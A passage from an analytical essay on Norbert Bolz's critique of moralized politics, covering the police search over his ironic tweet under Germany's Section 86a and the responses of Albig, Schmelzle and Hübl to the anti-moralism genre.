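The prosecutors followed the case law of the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court, under which a person who uses a forbidden symbol escapes punishment only if their critical stance is "clearly recognizable". Both the prosecutors and the judge had the taz item in the file. The department mentions a 2024 decision, which may be the one against CJ Hopkins, an American satirist living in Berlin. According to Multipolar, a magazine firmly on the side of the accused, Hopkins had posted a picture of a medical mask with a swastika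 showing through it. The local court acquitted him because a minute's thought was enough to see that he did not support the Nazis. In September 2024 the Kammergericht found him guilty, ruling that he had criticized only the state's pandemic measures and not National Socialism.

That reasoning is a problem for Bolz, since his target was "woke" politics. The constitutional lawyer Dietrich Murswiek, whom Multipolar also quotes, thinks it reverses the joke's meaning, because Bolz used the slogan against tendencies he considers totalitarian. Murswiek seems right, since comparing someone to the Nazis only works as an insult if speaker and audience both despise the Nazis. The prosecutors' best argument is that Section 86a is supposed to keep these slogans out of everyday speech altogether, and that repeated joking would bring them back as surely as repeated sincere use.

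Section 86a imposes much the kind of taboo Bolz dislikes, but the case does not fit his argument very well. The least moralizing version of the law would forbid the slogan whatever the speaker thinks of the Nazis. Courts could easily check for violations, but they would have to convict Bolz and anyone who quoted the slogan to condemn it. His best defence is the exemption for a critical stance, which requires someone to examine his attitude.

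Several of Bolz's political opponents also criticized the search, which he might not have expected. The European Conservative's *German Scholar's Home Raided Over Ironic Tweet* reports that Ricarda Lang, a former leader of the Greens, called such searches absurd and said they undermine trust in the rule of law. Ralf Fücks, another Green, spoke of an abuse of justice. Fabio De Masi, of the left-wing populist party BSW, called the search scandalous and disproportionate. The former justice minister Marco Buschmann, a liberal, thought the post might be distasteful but was no crime. Even the taz, which Bolz had been mocking, found a search over such a tweet disproportionate. These few public figures don't represent the whole country, but they all distinguished between an opponent and a criminal. Bolz himself said that the "despotic reality" he had described for years had caught up with him. Brussels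 Signal reported that he also told his readers on X that he would talk only about trees from now on. The joke alludes to Bertolt Brecht, who wrote in exile from the Nazis that a conversation about trees was almost a crime because it meant keeping silent about so many other crimes.

There is better evidence for moralizing in how the authorities present this kind of work. According to The European Conservative, the office that first flagged the post was *Hessen gegen Hetze* ("Hesse against incitement"), which belongs to the state of Hesse. The writers' association PEN Berlin had complained about such language three months before the police visited Bolz, without referring to him. PEN Berlin's *Yes, even hate can be a legitimate opinion* (2025) objects that "hatred and incitement" is not a legal category, and that officials use it for opinions that are merely repugnant. PEN Berlin was responding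 to a police "action day" in June 2025 with more than 180 operations, 65 of them house searches. It argued that the police should prosecute crimes and leave sending messages to associations and political parties. Luhmann could have made the same complaint, but it fits the action day better than the Bolz case, in which the official papers contain no moral language about him. The prosecutors did not file his case as a hate crime, a label they keep for hostility towards groups.

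The Berlin figures do not show a campaign against people like Bolz either. In its answer to Vallendar, the department lists 1,759 new Section 86a cases in 2020, 1,247 in 2021 and 3,505 in 2024. It links the rise to the Gaza conflict after 7 October 2023. Well over a third of the 2024 cases had no known suspect. Nobody counts how many cases led to a search, or how many prosecutors dropped because a post was ironic, so the figures cannot show whether Bolz's treatment was typical.

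By mid-November 2025 Bolz had not appealed against the warrant, and in its answer the department mentioned neither a charge nor a decision to drop the case. Hopkins had taken his conviction to the Federal Constitutional Court. His lawyer told Multipolar in December that he could not predict when the court would rule. If it rejects the Kammergericht's test, prosecutors would have much less reason to pursue a joke like Bolz's.

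## How German reviewers and critics answered

Reviews of Bolz's essay are hard to find, although many public figures commented on the police visit to him. Searches of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Deutschlandfunk Kultur and the review digest Perlentaucher turned up none, though some may exist. The fullest response is a book that treats the essay as one example of a genre.

### Albig's reply

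In *Moralophobia*, Jörg-Uwe Albig (2022) set out to explain how "the rage against the good" came into the world. His introduction includes a gibe at the title *Keine Macht der Moral!*, but he neither names Bolz nor discusses his argument, so he is responding more to a slogan and a mood than to the essay. Still, he devotes chapters to Machiavelli, Nietzsche and Gehlen, all of whom Bolz draws on.

Albig is puzzled that today's rebels against morality, in their tweed jackets, complain about a "culture of prohibition" although Germans have probably never been free to do so much. Earlier rebels grew their hair long and broke sexual taboos, and some went to prison. Paragraph 175 of the criminal code punished some homosexual acts until 1994. In 1990, courts convicted 96 people under it, and ten were in prison. Albig concludes that the new rebels want privileges back, such as driving at 250 kilometres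 an hour or touching women without their consent. He contrasts this with the French declaration of rights of 1789, which defined freedom as being able to do whatever does not harm someone else.

This is funny and partly right, but it is an argument about motives, so it has the same weakness as Bolz's remarks about the religious needs of environmentalists. A man who loves his sports car may still be right about what a speed limit would achieve. Not all the critics fit the description, either. The Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties group, had no obvious privilege to defend when it published an article criticizing morality as impatient. The article argues that democracy, which Weber compared to drilling slowly through thick boards, needs patience, and that too much morality turns opponents into enemies.

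Albig also criticizes the philosophers. Neuhäuser and Seidel (2021) define moralism partly as overstepping one's competence by criticizing others without the standing to do so, and partly as moral judgment in the wrong place, for instance about art or international politics. Albig takes this to mean that morality is for specialists and special occasions. He compares it to the anthropologist Mary Douglas's definition of dirt as matter in the wrong place. This reading is unfair to their volume, because some of its contributors defend moralistic criticism. But Albig has found a real difficulty, since people often disagree about who has standing. In 1960 a father who beat his son could tell a neighbour who objected that it was none of her business, and many people would have agreed with him.

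Albig then argues that the complaint is very old. In one of Plato's dialogues, Callicles calls egoism a law of nature and everything else an unnatural agreement among men, and Nietzsche announced his "campaign against morality" in 1881. The complaint's age doesn't show that it is wrong. Albig's stronger argument is a list of what morality has achieved. He credits it with ending slavery, torture and the death penalty in large parts of the world, along with duels and the beating of children. He also credits it with winning women the vote and making wars of conquest illegal.

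He sees a single process behind the list. People outlaw violence and keep widening the definition, which now also covers racism, exploitation and the destruction of the environment. Bolz could object to this widening. Most people think one may use force against violence, or at least call the police. If exploitation is violence, an employer who pays badly becomes an attacker, and it gets harder to negotiate a wage with him.

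### What the reforms needed

Albig's theory of progress relies on the sociologist Norbert Elias's *Über den Prozess der Zivilisation* ("The Civilizing Process", 1939). Elias described how Europeans gradually learned to control their impulses from the eleventh century on, mostly through habit and imitation, without anyone planning it. Central states stopped allowing their subjects to maim and enslave one another. More importantly, the division of labour made people depend on each other, so they had to deal more fairly for anything to work. That is why blood feuds survived longest in mountains and on islands.

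Albig supports this with figures from the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, who in 1981 compared homicide statistics from 30 periods of English history and found that the murder rate had fallen steeply since the thirteenth century. These figures are good evidence that violence declined but much weaker evidence that moral campaigning helped cause it, because much of the decline came centuries before anything like an NGO existed. Elias's explanation also rests on state power and interlocking interests, which is closer to Bolz's view of politics than to Albig's.

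Elias's theory also poses a problem for Bolz. In Albig's summary, people's feelings become more differentiated almost automatically as society does. Bolz fears that moralized politics will destroy differentiation, but if Elias is right, differentiation also keeps producing new moral demands, and a modern society can't expect them to stop. Elias used "differentiation" to mean the division of labour, while Luhmann used it to mean systems with separate standards, so the two views don't flatly contradict each other.

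Bolz could best answer Albig by arguing that moral feeling alone abolished very little, and that reformers also needed interests, law and compromise. British abolition supports this. In 1806 the abolitionist lawyer James Stephen drafted a bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Its supporters presented it as a wartime measure against France, and William Wilberforce, the best-known abolitionist in Parliament, deliberately said little. The bill passed, and Parliament banned the rest of the British slave trade a year later. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted 20 million pounds for the slaveholders and nothing for the slaves. Most of the slaves had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. A politician who saw slaveholders only as criminals would have found it hard to vote for that payment.

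Bolz does not seem to have made this reply himself. It follows easily from the idea that good and bad are at best a matter of negotiation, but the publisher does not apply that idea to any past reform in its summary.

The reply shows that moral conviction was not enough, but it doesn't show that Britain could have done without it. Stephen hid his moral motive in 1806, but without it he would have had no reason to draft the bill. Interests did play a part across the ocean, where the slaves who revolted in Jamaica at the end of 1831 made slavery look more dangerous to keep. But slaves had no seat in the negotiations over their freedom, and people with moral reasons had to raise the matter there.

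The ban on beating children is harder for Bolz to explain. In 2000 the German parliament gave children a right to an upbringing without violence, even though children cannot vote or strike, and whatever adults gain from having grown up unbeaten comes decades later. Bolz could point out that lawmakers put the right into the civil code and created no new criminal penalty for parents. They presumably hoped to change habits without filling the courts. That restraint was sensible, but the aim was moral from the start.

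Albig's list shows that reformers needed moral reasons, but it does not show that they needed to despise their opponents, which is what Bolz means by moralization. Abraham Lincoln condemned slavery without despising Southerners. In an 1854 speech at Peoria, Illinois, he called slavery a monstrous injustice but also said that Southerners were just what Northerners would be in their situation. His restraint did not prevent the Civil War, though. Some compromises also deserve to fail, including the earlier ones that had kept the peace at the slaves' expense. The compromise of 1850 included a law that obliged people in free states to help catch runaways.

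Perhaps Bolz would accept moral politics of Lincoln's kind. According to the blurb on the bookseller jpc's page for his later book *Zurück zur Normalität*, there is hope of a return from "moral excesses" to a "moral normality" that goes without saying. This sounds much less like politics beyond good and evil. It also comes close to playing normality off against morality, which Albig had accused the whole genre of doing. In 1960, a father's right to beat his son went without saying. Somebody had to question it, and probably looked like a moralizer at the time.

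The political scientist Cord Schmelzle, of the Free University of Berlin, sides with Albig, with a reservation. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Greens, summarizes his view in *Die Moralisierung der Politik*, its announcement of a public launch for his new book, planned for 30 November 2026 in Berlin. He argues that moral interventions help societies correct themselves but sometimes go too far, so people should learn to argue better about morality instead of banishing it from politics. He also sees criticism of morality as an attempt to preserve existing power. That is too sweeping, since Bernd Stegemann, for one, attacked moralizing because he thought it was holding back the left.

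### Hübl and the moral spectacle

Philipp Hübl (2024), a philosopher who has taught in Stuttgart and Berlin, shares much of Bolz's irritation in *Moralspektakel* but explains it differently. He speaks of a moral spectacle when people use moral language mainly to gain status, show which group they belong to, attack others or defend themselves, and only secondarily to solve the problem they are talking about.

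Hübl argues that people have always competed for status, and that being seen as good is one way to get it. Digital media now give everyone an audience and keep every remark on record, and often people see nothing of one another but their words. Writing "I am always helpful" takes a few seconds, while helping a friend renovate a flat takes a weekend. If both earn the same admiration, people will make such claims much more often than they help.

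Hübl rejects the explanation that moralizing is a new religion, which is roughly what Bolz said of the environmental movement in 2020 and Grau said of morality in general. Hübl thinks this explanation is partly true but cannot account for how widespread moralizing is, since the New Right, conservative populists and religious fundamentalists do it too. He gives the example of J.K. Rowling's books. American fundamentalists burned them in 2001 because they were about witches, some Republican voters burned them in 2017 after she criticized Donald Trump, and left-wing activists burned them in 2020 in the dispute over transgender people. Bolz blames protest movements and NGOs for moralizing politics, so he would have to explain why their opponents behave so similarly.

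Hübl prefers large representative surveys and experiments as evidence, and he acknowledges their limits. Many famous psychological experiments gave different results when researchers repeated them with more people. More than 96 per cent of the subjects came from Western industrial democracies, and most of those were students at American universities. He therefore puts more trust in cross-cultural comparisons and reviews that combine many studies.

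Hübl's evidence supports some of his claims better than others. He mentions more than a thousand documented cases, from all political camps, in which people tried to intimidate someone over their views. These cases show that such intimidation happens, but the compilers of the lists were looking for it, so the number is weak evidence of how common it is. Hübl also believes that public debate has moved from substantive questions to symbolic ones over the past ten years. To show that, one would have to sample debates from different years and classify them by the same rule, not just collect striking recent examples.

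The rule would also be hard to write. Hübl calls a question symbolic if the answer has hardly any demonstrable effect on people's lives, such as whether Finland's prime minister should have danced at a private party. That definition seems fair, but it would probably also cover the uproar Albig recalls from 1970, when a woman first spoke from the Bundestag lectern in trousers. That quarrel was partly about whether women had to satisfy the men in the room before they could take part in politics.

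Hübl is not quite consistent about which political side is worse. He reports studies in which people of every political persuasion deny facts that disturb their worldview, and says this is somewhat more typical of progressives. But soon afterwards he writes that authoritarian and ideological thinking is spread fairly evenly and that the topic matters most. If the second statement is right, the studies give little support to a complaint aimed specifically at protest movements.

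David Shor's case shows what Hübl is worried about. In 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Shor, an American data analyst, shared a study by the political scientist Omar Wasow. Wasow had found that past violent protests against racism had driven voters to the Republicans, while peaceful ones had not. Some Twitter users read this as an attack on the movement and put pressure on Shor's employer, which dismissed him. They wanted less racism, but they punished Shor for sharing evidence about how to achieve it. Wasow's finding is also awkward for Bolz, because peaceful marches against racism are among the most moral forms of politics, and they did not drive those voters away.

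Hübl himself calls the closing part of his book a defence of morality. Its eight proposals include favouring deeds over symbols and universalism over relativism. He separates everyday morality, which is partial and short-sighted, from a universal ethics of human rights, and wants people to rely more on the second. In disputes he wants them to think like judges, who hear all sides before they decide, and to ask what harm somebody has done. Bolz's claim that good and bad are at best negotiable in politics conflicts with this approach, because a judge needs a law to apply.

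Hübl's evidence also doesn't support Bolz's demand for politics without morality. At most it shows that many people use moral language for their own advantage, and that this makes debates more hostile and compromises rarer. Bolz would need evidence that disputes end better when nobody gives moral reasons at all. One of Hübl's examples suggests the opposite. He reports that researchers found about 90 per cent of certain carbon certificates to be worthless, so a company that bought enough to cover 1,000 tonnes of emissions had offset only about 100. The company was showing off, but a stricter look at whether it kept its promise is what exposes it. Someone who had given up moral standards in politics could record the 900-tonne shortfall but would have trouble explaining why the company owed anyone the missing offsets.

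Hübl adds that accusing others of moralizing is itself a way of showing off one's morals, because the accuser implies that he cares about the real problems. He says the same of authors who write books about moral display, evidently including himself.
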